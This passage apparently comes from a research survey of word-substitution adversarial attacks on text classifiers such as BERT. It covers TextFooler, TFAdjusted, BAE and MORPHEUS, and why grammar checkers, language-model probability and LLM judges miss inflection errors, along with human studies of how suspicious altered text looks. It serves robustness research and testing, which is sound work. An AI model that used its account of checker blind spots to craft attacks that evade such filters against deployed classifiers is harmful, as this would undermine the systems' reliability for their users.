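The word threshold is probably the main cause. BAE, an attack that takes its candidates from BERT, requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 but has no word threshold. Against the BERT news classifier, only 7.7% of its swaps were morphological and 89.4% were "other". Human raters in Hauser and colleagues' study gave BAE's swaps an average of 1.85 out of 7 for preserving meaning, the lowest of four attacks. A fairly strict sentence threshold was therefore not enough to remove unrelated words. The comparison with TFAdjusted is imperfect, since the two attacks take candidates from different sources and TFAdjusted's sentence threshold is even higher.

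Hauser and colleagues found that, within the word threshold, all four attacks tend to pick replacements with low cosine similarity to the original word, and that most of them pick rare words. In TextFooler's attacks on AG-News, the typical word it removed occurred 736 times in the classifier's training data, and the typical replacement occurred 18 times. Raising the word threshold to 0.9 excludes the less similar words that these attacks usually use.

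A threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 might keep more synonyms without letting the unrelated words back in. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler at several such settings, comparing each altered text with the original rather than the previous version. On AG-News, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of texts with a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.85, and on 7.5% when these were raised to 0.8 and 0.9. They did not sort the swaps by type, so we don't know at what point word forms begin to make up most of the swaps. Running Chiang and Lee's program on the output of such attacks would show this.

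### How far the result can be trusted

Some swaps in the "other" group preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee regard the group as mostly invalid because WordNet does not list the words as synonyms, but they did not ask people to judge it. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps as preserving the meaning, while synonyms and word forms together make up only 9% of its swaps in Chiang and Lee's counts. Even if raters accepted all of those, the remaining 15 percentage points would have to come from "other" words. The two figures come from different runs, and Hauser and colleagues' sample had only 100 swaps, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

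This matters most for TFAdjusted, whose "other" words are probably better than TextFooler's because they had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original. One of its swaps, "wares" for "goods", is not a change of word form, but it is not obviously wrong. The table therefore does not show that only 4.3% of TFAdjusted's swaps are acceptable.

The TFAdjusted counts also come from a single set of news items. For TextFooler, Chiang and Lee also sorted the swaps on film reviews, and morphological substitutions made up 5.7% on SST-2 and 6.6% on IMDB, close to the 5.0% on AG-News. They give no such figures for TFAdjusted. SST-2 would be a poor test because TFAdjusted rarely succeeded on it. But Yoo and colleagues' collection includes TFAdjusted's attacks on IMDB, so the sorting program could provide a second count without new attacks.

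All of this work is on English, and Chiang and Lee are unsure whether attacks in other languages have the same problems. There is some reason to expect that they do. In *The Multilingual Paraphrase Database*, Ganitkevitch and Callison-Burch find paraphrases in other languages by looking for words that share an English translation. Because English adjectives have no gender or number, this method groups the French "grand", "grande", "grands" and "grandes" together as paraphrases. An attack that used these groups would start with even more word forms among its candidates.

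### Would a better encoder help?

A high similarity score does not prove that an adversarial example is good, though some researchers still treat it as proof. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacked language models that review scientific papers, using TextFooler among other methods. TextFooler's edits had an average similarity of 0.989 with the original text, and the paper describes most of the attacks' changes as "subtle and semantically faithful". The edits may well have been faithful, but the score cannot establish this, because encoders can also give high scores to edits that reverse the meaning with a negation or an antonym. The score also doesn't measure whether the edits were grammatical.

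Newer tests show that encoders differ in how well they detect a change of meaning. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models erred on 31% of antonym swaps and 29% of negations. One model, sentence-t5-large, did best on every kind of change, while another that had been the best small model on a popular general benchmark came twentieth. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that only some encoders could distinguish edits that keep a sentence's meaning from edits that negate it.

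An encoder that did well on these tests would help a synonym attack reject antonyms, and perhaps synonyms in the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee recommend trying DiffCSE, an encoder designed to detect small differences between sentences, for the same reason. But an encoder can do well on these tests without rejecting changes in word form. "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted" means much the same as the original headline, so an encoder that measured meaning perfectly should give it a high score despite the grammatical error.

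Replacing the encoder with a large language model does not remove this problem if the model judges only meaning. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts for testing, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same. It also measured the edit distance between the texts in each pair, because a judge might approve a pair simply for being nearly identical. This risk is especially high for changes of word form. Changing "film" to "films" in the review about the Philip Glass soundtrack alters one character in 53, a length-normalized edit distance of about 0.02, compared with a median of 0.13 for the service's own character-level edits.

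A tester who wants only synonyms can remove word forms more directly, by rejecting any candidate with the same lemma as the original word. LemmInflect can identify inflections, and WordNet links many words to their derivations. This rule would exclude 530 of the 1,227 swaps in TFAdjusted's attacks on the BERT news classifier. The attack would then need to find other replacements for those words or fail, so its success rate on AG-News, already about 5%, would probably drop further. The rule would also exclude harmless changes like "film" to "films", because only a grammar check could distinguish them from harmful ones.

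## Checking grammar automatically

Most changes of word form make the sentence ungrammatical, so an attack that needs grammatical output must have a filter that catches nearly all the errors. Few attacks have one. Of the eight synonym attacks whose constraints Chiang and Lee list, four have no grammatical constraint and two require only a matching part of speech. GeneticAttack limits how improbable the text may become, and only TFAdjusted runs a grammar checker, LanguageTool.

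### How LanguageTool finds an error

LanguageTool's *development overview* explains that the program's rules describe errors, not correct sentences. If a text matches none of the error patterns, the program reports nothing, so a clean report doesn't mean that it has parsed the sentence and found it correct.

LanguageTool splits a text into sentences and words and gives each word every part-of-speech tag it could have. "Return", for example, is first tagged as both a noun and a verb. A set of rules called the disambiguator then removes tags that don't fit the context. Finally, the program compares the sentence with its error patterns, which can refer to particular words, tags or both. According to Morris and colleagues, LanguageTool has thousands of hand-written rules for English, and it also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and commonly confused words.

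The overview prints a sample rule for verbs after "has" and "have". It reports an error when all of these are true:

- The first word is "has" or "have".
- The second word can be a past tense, a base form or a present tense without "-s".
- The second word cannot also be a past participle, an uncountable noun, an adjective or an adverb.
- The third word is not an "-ing" form.

"She has gave up" matches this pattern, and the program suggests "given". "She has watched it" does not match, because "watched" can be a participle. The pattern also misses "She has gives up", because it leaves out verbs ending in "-s", and "She has already gave up", because another word comes between "has" and the verb. Other rules may catch these two errors, but only if someone has written them.

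### Why the rules have exceptions

Many English words have more than one use, so a simple pattern will often match correct sentences. The page for LanguageTool's *Rule "'to' + non-base form"*, from a March 2026 version, lists four incorrect sentences that the rule detects, including "I was surprised to learns this." It also lists 37 sentences that the rule must not flag. One is "He spoke to chosen people", where "to" is a preposition. Another is "The guy who we spoke to seems fair", where "to" ends one clause and "seems" belongs to the next.

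Each exception to a grammar checker's rule can hide real errors. On the LanguageTool forum, a user named Jan reported that the rule for verbs after "did" had flagged "We did experiments to verify it." A developer replied that it was hard to prevent this false alarm without missing real errors, and added an exception only for "did experiments".

A grammar checker can also miss errors because of how it tags words. LanguageTool's *developing a disambiguator* notes that a good tagger is supposed to ignore small grammatical problems, which is unhelpful when the program is looking for them. If a tagger labels "miss" in "company miss" only as a noun, a rule that looks for a verb there will not match. The forum thread *English These* discusses a rule about "these" before a singular noun that did not work for "author", apparently because a disambiguation rule had removed all of the word's tags.

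### Counting errors before and after

TextAttack includes LanguageTool as a ready-made constraint. By default, the constraint uses LanguageTool's rules for American English, counts all the issues reported in the original and altered texts, and rejects the altered text if it has more. Users can allow additional issues, compare each version with the previous one instead of the original, or change the language setting.

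The code compares only the total number of errors, so it can miss a new error that replaces an old one. Suppose a review contains "I reccomend it", which LanguageTool flags as a misspelling. If an attack changes this to "I recommends it", an agreement error replaces the spelling error. The total is still one, so the text passes even if LanguageTool detects the new error.

The total also includes spelling and style issues, so an attack may reject a grammatical replacement because LanguageTool doesn't know the word. Ignoring the spelling and style rules would reduce this problem, and comparing which rules matched, and where, would avoid the earlier one.

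### What LanguageTool catches

LanguageTool detects many of the errors that synonym attacks make. Morris and colleagues used it to check 3,115 altered texts, and it found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The total number of errors rose by 39%, but the kinds tabulated earlier rose far more. Errors with a noun directly after "it", as in "so thick with wry it game", rose from 6 to 73.

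The rules with the largest increases all detect an error right after a short, common word such as "to", "can't", "a", "they" or "it", or one word later. Such words make good triggers because there are few of them and they limit what can follow.

These counts do not show how many errors LanguageTool missed, because nobody counted the errors independently. To measure that, someone has to put known errors into a text and see how many the program reports.

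### The verb-form test

Chiang and Lee changed the forms of verbs in the 1,039 AG-News test items in which LanguageTool had found no errors. They used NLTK to identify each verb's form and LemmInflect to supply a new one according to three rules.

| Original form | New form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense with "-s" | Base form | "company misses" to "company miss" |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | "Phelps won" to "Phelps winning" |
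| Any other form | Present tense with "-s" | "IBM to hire" to "IBM to hires" |

LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors for every 4.37 changed verbs. If every change was an error and every report corresponded to one change, it detected 22% of the errors (0.97 / 4.37).

But the rules do not always cause an error. LanguageTool detected no errors in the three randomly chosen examples that Chiang and Lee print, which contain eight changed verbs in total.

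| Altered text | Is the change an error? |
|---|---|
| "Storage, servers bruises HP earnings update" | Yes |
| "Earnings per share rise compares with a year ago" | Not if "rise" is a noun |
| "company miss analysts' expectations" | Not in British English |
| "IBM to hires even more new workers" | Yes |
| "the computes giant" | Yes |
| "plans to has its biggest headcount" | Yes |
| "Phelps winning the gold medal" | Not by itself, in a headline or caption |
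| "and sets a world record" | Not by itself |

Headlines leave out articles and forms of "be", which makes some of these changes acceptable. "Earnings per share rise" can be short for "the rise in earnings per share", and "Phelps winning the gold medal" would work as a photo caption. Other changes are ungrammatical even in a headline. In the headline construction "IBM to hire", which means that IBM is going to hire, the verb after "to" must still be in the base form.

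The last two changes are in the same sentence, which has at least one error because "and" cannot join "winning" and "sets". This makes about five errors among the eight changes. If the same proportion held for all 1,039 texts, there would be 4.37 × 5/8 = 2.7 real errors per text, and LanguageTool would have caught 36% of them. Eight verbs are too few for a reliable estimate, but 22% is probably somewhat too low. LanguageTool missed most of the errors at either rate.

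The choice of texts may also have affected the result. Only 1,039 of the 7,600 items in the AG-News test set (14%) had no reported errors. LanguageTool reported errors in the other 86%, although these are published news items. Many of those reports are probably false alarms caused by names, abbreviations and leftover formatting codes. The 1,039 items may be ones that match few of LanguageTool's patterns, and it might catch a different share of errors in the rest.

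### Whether trigger words explain the misses

Several of the missed errors have no trigger word. To catch "servers bruises", a rule would have to recognise the noun "servers" as the subject and "bruises" as its verb, although "bruises" can also be a noun. If the subject were "they", the rule about verbs after "they" could apply. TFAdjusted's "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil marketed" also lack a trigger word.

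But "IBM to hires" and "plans to has" both contain "to", so trigger words can't be the whole explanation. "Hires" can be a plural noun, as in "new hires", so "to hires" looks like "gave rise to demands", which the rule for "to" must not flag. "Has" is never a noun, so "plans to has" needs another explanation. It might have fallen under an exception for sentences like "The guy who we spoke to seems fair", but Chiang and Lee did not trace the cause.

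The current version may do better, since Chiang and Lee's paper dates from 2022 and the March 2026 page for the "to" rule lists "Sami has to has his own apartment" as an error it detects. A tester should therefore repeat the test before applying the 22% figure to a current release (version 6.8 came out in May 2026). Sorting the changed verbs by what comes before them would also help. If the program catches "they returns" but misses "the players returns", and does the same with many other verbs, then trigger words matter a lot.

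### How many bad swaps get through

When most candidate swaps are ungrammatical, even a fairly good checker lets many of them through. Suppose 85 of 100 swaps are ungrammatical, close to the earlier estimates for English inflections. A checker that catches 22% of these and has no false alarms removes about 19. That leaves 66 ungrammatical swaps and 15 grammatical ones, so about 82% of the swaps that pass are still ungrammatical.

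| Share of errors caught | Bad swaps left | Good swaps left | Share of passing swaps that are ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 66.3 | 15 | 82% |
| 36% | 54.4 | 15 | 78% |
| 50% | 42.5 | 15 | 74% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 15 | 36% |
| 98% | 1.7 | 15 | 10% |

In general, if b is the share of candidates that are ungrammatical, r is the share of these that the checker catches, and f is the share of grammatical candidates that it wrongly rejects, then the ungrammatical share of what passes is

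b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

False alarms increase the ungrammatical share of the remaining swaps because they remove grammatical ones. If the checker catches 90% of ungrammatical swaps (r) and wrongly flags 20% of grammatical ones (f), that share is 41%, compared with 36% if there are no false alarms.

A real attack may make more grammatical errors than the formula predicts. The formula treats the swaps that pass the checker as the final output, but the attack then chooses those that fool the classifier, and these may be ungrammatical more often than the rest. The attack also keeps trying candidates until one passes, so it tends to find errors the checker misses. Chiang and Lee similarly say that TFAdjusted exposes a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

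### What the other checks can detect

The main alternatives use different information, so they miss different errors.

| Check | What it uses | An error it can detect | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech matching | The category of the old and new word | "oil marketed", if nouns and verbs cannot replace each other | "to returned" |
| LanguageTool | Patterns of words and tags | "can't compares" | "servers bruises" |
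| GPT-2 constraint in TextAttack | The swapped word and the words before it | "can't compares" | "The lists of banned players is long" |
| Acceptability classifier | A whole sentence, with one verdict for each | An error in an otherwise acceptable sentence | A second error in a sentence it already rejects |
| Error detection or correction model | Each word in its sentence | A wrong ending far from the word that requires another | Errors unlike those in its training data |
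| Large language model as judge | The whole text and the tester's instructions | A wrong ending far from the word that requires another | An error that does not obscure the meaning |

The examples illustrate what each method's design makes possible or difficult, and are not test results. Part-of-speech matching is the most limited method because it ignores the rest of the sentence once the tagger has labelled the words. However, it is a quick way to remove some derivations before a slower check.

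### Language-model probability

A language model gives each word a probability based on its context, and ungrammatical words tend to get low probabilities. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

The GPT-2 constraint in TextAttack compares the log-probabilities of only the original word and its replacement, given the words before them. This can show that "compares" is unlikely after "can't". But if an attack changes "The list of banned players is long" to "The lists of banned players is long", the constraint can't detect the agreement error, because it scores "lists" based only on "The" and doesn't score "is". Comparing the probabilities of the two complete sentences avoids this problem.

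Even then, a sentence can be improbable for reasons other than grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with eight sentences made from "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. People write about one moon far more often than about several, and here that outweighs the agreement error.

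Their mathematical model separates the two influences. Let P(m) be the probability that someone wants to express the message m, ε the small chance of making an error, and K the number of different errors possible at each step. A grammatical sentence s that expresses m then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε). A version s' with one error has a probability of about P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives

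P(s) / P(s') ≈ K/ε

Comparing a correct sentence with a faulty version of it cancels out the probability of the message, so the comparison gives some evidence about grammar, however unusual the message is. A fixed limit on perplexity lacks this advantage because it compares sentences with different messages.

Hu and colleagues tested both uses with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs whose sentences differed by a small grammatical change. When the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, the area under the ROC curve never exceeded 0.75. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5.

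They also tried to correct the scores for length and rare words. One such score, SLOR, is

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log p(word given the words before it) − log p(word)]

N is the number of words or word pieces, and p(word) depends only on how common the word is. SLOR and the simple average log-probability separated the sentences better than the other scores, but still poorly.

An attack always has the original sentence, so it can use the paired comparison. But every pair in such a benchmark contains an ungrammatical sentence, while an attack also produces pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. If a swap changes the message from m to m' but keeps the sentence grammatical, the ratio of the two probabilities is P(m)/P(m') instead of K/ε. With invented values of K = 50 and ε = 0.01, an error makes a sentence 5,000 times less probable. A grammatical change from "the moon" to "the moons" could easily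 lower the probability as much. The checker needs a cutoff for the drop in probability, and no cutoff will perfectly separate errors from unusual messages.

Recent attack papers often report several of these measures, and the measures can disagree. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) compares texts from several attacks on the Amazon-LB dataset. PWWS had a perplexity of 194 and a score of 21.01 for the increase in grammatical errors. BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from BERT, had a higher perplexity of 1,281 but an increase in errors of only 3.56. Lower is better on both measures, so they rank the two attacks in opposite order.

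Their own attack scored best on both measures, with a perplexity of 26 and slightly fewer errors than the originals. However, it keeps the first half of each text and has GPT-2 write the rest, so fluent output is unsurprising. We can infer little from those scores about attacks that change single words.

### Acceptability classifiers and correction models

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains example sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier trained on CoLA can use the whole sentence, so it may detect an agreement error even when several words separate the subject and verb.

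TextAttack offers a constraint of this kind, with BERT as the default classifier. It counts the acceptable sentences in the original and altered texts and limits the difference. This works badly if the classifier already rejects the original, because a new error can't lower the count any further. AG-News items are likely to cause this problem because of their run-on headlines.

CoLA also covers many points of syntax besides word forms, so a classifier could score well overall and still do poorly on agreement or verb endings. A tester therefore needs separate figures for these errors.

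A grammatical error detection model labels individual words as right or wrong, and a correction model rewrites the sentence. Developers often train both on essays by language learners, which contain many wrong inflections. Either can help locate the problem. If a correction model changes "to returned" back to "to return", for example, that is good evidence that the swap caused an error. (The same models can also serve as a defence, by repairing a text before the classifier receives it.)

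The tester should look only at edits to the swapped word and the words that have to agree with it. Correction models sometimes rewrite acceptable phrases to make them more natural, so counting every edit as an error would produce many false alarms.

A grammar checker that works well on ordinary writing may not work as well on attacks. In *Using human judgments to examine the validity of automated grammar*, Crossley, Bradfield and Bustamante introduce GAMET, a program based on LanguageTool 3.2 that counts errors in writing samples. Comparing its results with human judgments makes sense for that purpose, but the comparison covers only the mistakes people make when they write. Morris and colleagues found that attacks often produce errors that people rarely make, such as "we can appreciative it".

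### Large language models as judges

Large language models are good at choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, tested several models on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in 67 grammatical categories, and on similar Chinese and Russian sets. GPT-4o was close to perfect on many categories in initial tests, so the researchers concentrated on the harder ones. For English, these were categories in which it scored 90% or less. None of them concerned subject-verb agreement, which suggests that GPT-4o scored above 90% on it without special help.

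For the harder categories, a model first wrote a short explanation of the relevant grammar rule, which was then added to the prompt. On the hard English categories, GPT-4o averaged 90.2% with the right explanation, 95.2% when it also reasoned step by step, and 75.8% with an explanation of an irrelevant rule. It scored only 77.8% when given explanations for all the English categories together, so a long list of grammar rules in the prompt may not help much.

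The closest result for word forms comes from Russian, where GPT-4o scored about 97% with an explanation and GPT-3.5 about 84% on the harder kinds of subject-predicate agreement. Current models are much more capable, but a tester would still have to measure how well they do on the kinds of swap an attack produces.

Scheinberg and colleagues report that the models often began by paraphrasing the two sentences, and the paraphrases left out the grammatical detail that made one of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this with two sentences about a popsicle, concluded that both were grammatical, and then chose the ungrammatical one as clearer. This mistake is especially relevant to word-form changes, because any sensible paraphrase of "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted" would correct "Voted" to "Vote".

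The way a model is questioned also affects its answers. Scheinberg and colleagues found that models tended to label a sentence acceptable when it was shown alone, so the researchers showed both sentences of each pair and varied the order. Hu and colleagues note that direct questions can underestimate what a model has learned about grammar, because the answer also depends on whether the model can interpret the word "grammatical".

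Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, got more encouraging results from ratings. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 reliably distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical versions of two constructions: the inversion of subject and auxiliary verb in questions, and the parasitic gap (as in "Which report did you file without reading?"). Neither construction tests agreement or verb endings.

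Asking a judge whether the original or the altered sentence is better will not work as a filter, because the judge will usually pick the original, even over a harmless change like "film" to "films". Na and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare the grammar of their texts with that of a rival attack's, and ChatGPT picked theirs by 112 to 54. This result ranks the two attacks but does not show how many texts from either were grammatical.

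A better question is whether the altered sentence contains a grammatical error that the original does not. The prompt should name the variety of English, point out the changed word, and allow the answer that both sentences are grammatical. It should also tell the model to ignore changes in meaning, which another constraint can handle.

### Testing a checker before an attack

Chiang and Lee recommend testing grammar checkers on the kind of abnormal sentences that attacks produce. The following procedure can test any of the checks above on sentences with word-form changes.

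1. **Collect originals from the target dataset.** Include headlines, fragments and informal posts if the dataset has them. A checker that works on complete sentences may fail on these.
2. **Make one swap in each text.** Use the attack's own source of replacements. With several errors in a text, one detection would be enough to reject it, which would hide how many errors the checker missed.
3. **Have people label the results.** They should decide whether each swap adds an error and agree beforehand which variety of English counts as correct. Keep the harmless swaps, because they are needed to measure false alarms.
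4. **Run the checker with the attack's settings.** Record the program version, the language setting and the decision for each pair. With LanguageTool, also record which rules matched, to find cases where a new error replaces an old one.
5. **Calculate the results for each type of error.** Separate agreement after pronouns from agreement after nouns, and verb forms after "to" from derivations. An average can hide a type of error that the checker almost never catches.
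6. **Repeat the test with the text as the attack will see it.** If the dataset is in lower case or already split into tokens, use that version of both the originals and the altered texts.

The last step matters for the MR film reviews, which are in lower case. LanguageTool's patterns ignore capitals by default, so lower-case text can still match them, but capitals help to identify names. For example, the "to" rule must not flag "It was moved to Drafts folder", but in lower case "drafts" could look like a verb with the wrong ending. Splitting the text into tokens can also cause problems, for example if it separates "can't" into two pieces that a rule does not match.

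The test needs a fairly large sample because a small difference in the catch rate has a large effect on the share of passing swaps that are ungrammatical. If a checker catches 90 of 100 labelled errors, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. If 85% of the candidates are ungrammatical and the checker raises no false alarms, 48% of the passing swaps would be ungrammatical at a true catch rate of 84%, and 18% at a rate of 96%. With 400 labelled errors, this range narrows to between 28% and 42%.

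After the attack, someone should also label a random sample of the successful examples, because the search may have found errors that were rare in the test set but that the checker always misses. If the share of ungrammatical examples is much higher than the formula predicted, the tester can add the missed errors to the test set, improve the checker and run the attack again.

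## Asking human readers

Human readers can judge an altered sentence in ways that a grammar checker cannot. Researchers have asked them whether the change introduced a grammatical error, whether it kept the meaning, whether a person could have written the result, and whether someone has tampered with it. The same sentence can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. "I highly recommends it" contains an error, but it keeps the meaning and could easily come from someone learning English. "Some clever smithereens", TextFooler's replacement for "some clever bits", is grammatical, but its meaning has changed and the wording is odd enough to look suspicious.

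Most studies with human readers used synonym attacks, which only sometimes change word forms. Only Tan and colleagues asked readers about sentences in which just the inflections had changed.

### Errors and meaning

A reader needs to see the original text to judge whether an attack introduced an error, because the error may have been the writer's. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend showing readers both versions and asking whether the changes introduced any errors. When Dyrmishi and colleagues did this, participants reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%, which fits the other evidence that it misses many.

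Participants had earlier judged the grammar of other texts, shown one at a time without the originals. They apparently thought that a computer had altered 44.6% of the texts in which they saw errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from this surprising result that perceived grammar errors do not explain why a text seems unnatural.

The paper may have reversed the readers' answers. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the text had no errors, but the paper's results count "yes" as an error. Other figures in the paper also suggest a reversal. BERT-Attack has the lowest rate of errors when texts appear alone (23.7%) and the highest rate of new errors when they appear beside the originals (55.4%). CLARE, another attack that takes its replacements from a language model, has the highest rate of errors when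 texts appear alone (53.8%) and the lowest rate of new errors when they appear beside the originals (16.4%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.91. The rates come from different texts, but that would not normally make the correlation so strongly negative.

If the answers are reversed, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts with errors and 44.6% of those without, as one would expect. Dyrmishi and colleagues published the individual answers, so someone could check whether they are reversed. Until someone does, the result is poor evidence that readers overlook bad grammar.

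Asking readers whether two texts are "similar" is more lenient than asking whether they mean the same, and asking for the correct label tests something else. Participants gave TextFooler's altered reviews the correct label 85.9% of the time, close to the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. But when they saw both versions and rated whether the meaning was the same, the ratings averaged only 2.47 on a scale where 2 is "somehow" and 3 is "almost". A review can remain positive while its details change, which may be acceptable when testing a sentiment classifier but not when testing a translation system.

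### Real or computer-altered?

Morris and colleagues tested whether altered text makes readers suspicious. They mixed original film reviews with versions altered by TextFooler, asked people whether each review was real or computer-altered, and collected 2,000 answers.

| Text | Judged real | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

People were right in 1,384 cases (814 + 570), or 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. They found 57% of the altered reviews suspicious, though later papers sometimes give that share as 69.2%.

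Readers' accuracy fell to 58.8% on TFAdjusted's reviews. Some of this improvement may come from changing fewer words. TFAdjusted changed 11.1% of the words in a review and TextFooler changed 18.9%, or about two and four words in a typical 20-word review, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rises with the number of changed words. The lower accuracy therefore does not show that TFAdjusted's word-form changes are hard to notice.

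Their own participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. Each person saw five of each, so their overall accuracy was (60.3 + 78.6) / 2 = 69.5%, almost the same as in the earlier test. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". This may help word-form changes escape suspicion, because a wrong ending often leaves the sentence easy to understand.

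A wrong word form can have little effect on readers' suspicion. In one pair of reviews from the Morris test, TextFooler changed "a formula family tearjerker" to "a formula families tearjerker" and "the plot's" to "the plots's", along with two other words. Five of the ten judges thought the result was computer-altered, but five of ten also thought so about the original. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, who reprint these votes in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, suggest that unusual words such as "tearjerker" and "brogue" may have made people suspicious of both versions.

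### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate individual film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), because a yes-or-no answer would not show whether someone was certain or only mildly doubtful. To alter reviews, the researchers used GeneticAttack, TextFooler, BAE and an attack that misspells words.

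| Text | Mean score | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

The last two columns show how much the cut-off matters. Readers suspected 21% of TextFooler's reviews if only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, and 65% if any score above 1 does. Tonni and colleagues point out that the looser cut-off brings their result closer to the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But with that cut-off, readers also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the other study, so the two studies' findings still differ on how well people can tell altered texts from originals.

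With either cut-off, the share of suspicious reviews is only 4 percentage points higher for TextFooler than for the originals. In the Morris test the gap was 38 points, although both studies used the same collection of film reviews. One possible reason is that only one in five of the reviews that Tonni and colleagues showed was an original, so their raters had fewer normal reviews for comparison.

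In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told raters that most of the reviews were computer-altered, but this did not help the raters distinguish altered reviews from originals. The mean score rose by a similar amount for both, from 2.24 to 2.58 for TextFooler's reviews and from 2.05 to 2.42 for the originals. A study that gives raters this information should therefore not compare its scores directly with those from a study that doesn't.

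People also often disagreed about individual reviews. Three raters gave the same score to only 43 of 315, so a single rating is weak evidence about any particular sentence, though one rating per sentence is enough to compare the averages of large groups.

Common automatic measures of similarity to the original text predicted suspicion poorly. The strongest correlation was −0.138, for BLEURT. Tonni and colleagues then trained a program on the human ratings, and it reached a correlation of 0.515. They made TextFooler reject candidates that this program scored as too suspicious. In 18 of 23 pairs, most raters thought the text from the modified TextFooler looked more human. This result is promising, but the sample is small and the comparison does not show whether the new texts were more grammatical.

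### Closeness to the original

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed people original texts alongside versions altered by TextFooler, with the changed words in colour. The participants rated how close each altered version was to the original, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

People judged altered film reviews more harshly when they saw them beside the originals. 69% of the reviews scored 1 or 2 for suspicion when shown alone, but only 42% scored 1 or 2 for closeness in separate ratings that showed the originals too (lower is better on both scales). The correlation between the two scores was 0.58, so a text that looks normal by itself can still seem quite different from the original.

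An ungrammatical text can also get a high closeness score. TextFooler changed "what the four feathers lacks is genuine sweep or feeling" to "what the four feathers rarity is genuine sweep or feel". The altered review got the best possible closeness score, although "rarity" is a noun where the sentence needs a verb. A closeness score therefore cannot replace a question about grammar.

Tonni and colleagues checked a larger set of 1,800 customer reviews for three kinds of change that might seem especially odd: altered names, words from other languages, and replacements with an inconsistent inflection or part of speech. Altering a name made the text seem an estimated 0.32 points more different. Inconsistent forms had almost no effect (0.01 points, p = 0.80), even though 598 of the reviews contained one.

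This result does not establish whether readers mind wrong inflections, because the category does not quite measure them. A replacement counted as inconsistent if its part-of-speech tag did not match any inflected form of the original word. "Technician" for "technical" counts, because a noun cannot be an inflection of that adjective. But "servicing" for "service" does not count, even if the sentence needs a noun, because "service" can also be a verb with an "-ing" form. Many of the errors MORPHEUS makes would therefore not count. The reviews without an inconsistent form still contained other TextFooler swaps, so the comparison was not with clean text.

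Tonni and colleagues then added constraints against all three kinds of change and reran the attack on the 449 reviews with the worst closeness scores. New ratings were better for 247 of them. However, most of the old scores came from a single rater, and some texts selected for bad scores will do better on a second rating even if nothing has changed. Rating the old versions again as well would have shown how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

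### Readers' judgments of MORPHEUS

Tan and colleagues asked whether people could have written the sentences that MORPHEUS produces. They randomly chose 130 altered questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 130 altered sentences from the translation test, all of which had badly damaged a model's output. Three crowdworkers rated each one. Tan and colleagues also collected ratings from native speakers of US English, selected with a survey and a fluency test.

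Raters chose the kind of person who could have written the sentence. "L2 speaker" meant someone experienced in English, and "beginner" meant someone who had just started learning it.

| Possible writer | Questions, native US raters | Questions, unrestricted raters | News, native US raters | News, unrestricted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 11.58% | 22.82% | 25.64% | 32.56% |
| L2 speaker | 42.82% | 53.58% | 42.30% | 52.82% |
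| Beginner | 31.79% | 17.17% | 23.33% | 10.25% |
| No human | 13.84% | 6.41% | 8.71% | 4.35% |

In about 95% of the unrestricted ratings across the two datasets, raters judged that a human could have written the sentence. Native US raters were about twice as likely as unrestricted raters to judge that no human could have written it, and much more likely to choose "beginner" as the writer's level of English.

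Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native raters are more used to L2 errors and more willing to believe that someone with a different first language might make an unfamiliar one. This is plausible, but they do not report how many of the unrestricted raters were non-native speakers. Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded their participants' English level, and those with better English reported more newly introduced errors, which supports the idea. However, people with professional proficiency, rather than native speakers, were best at spotting altered texts. They scored 64.6%, while the other two groups scored 54.8% and 57.0%.

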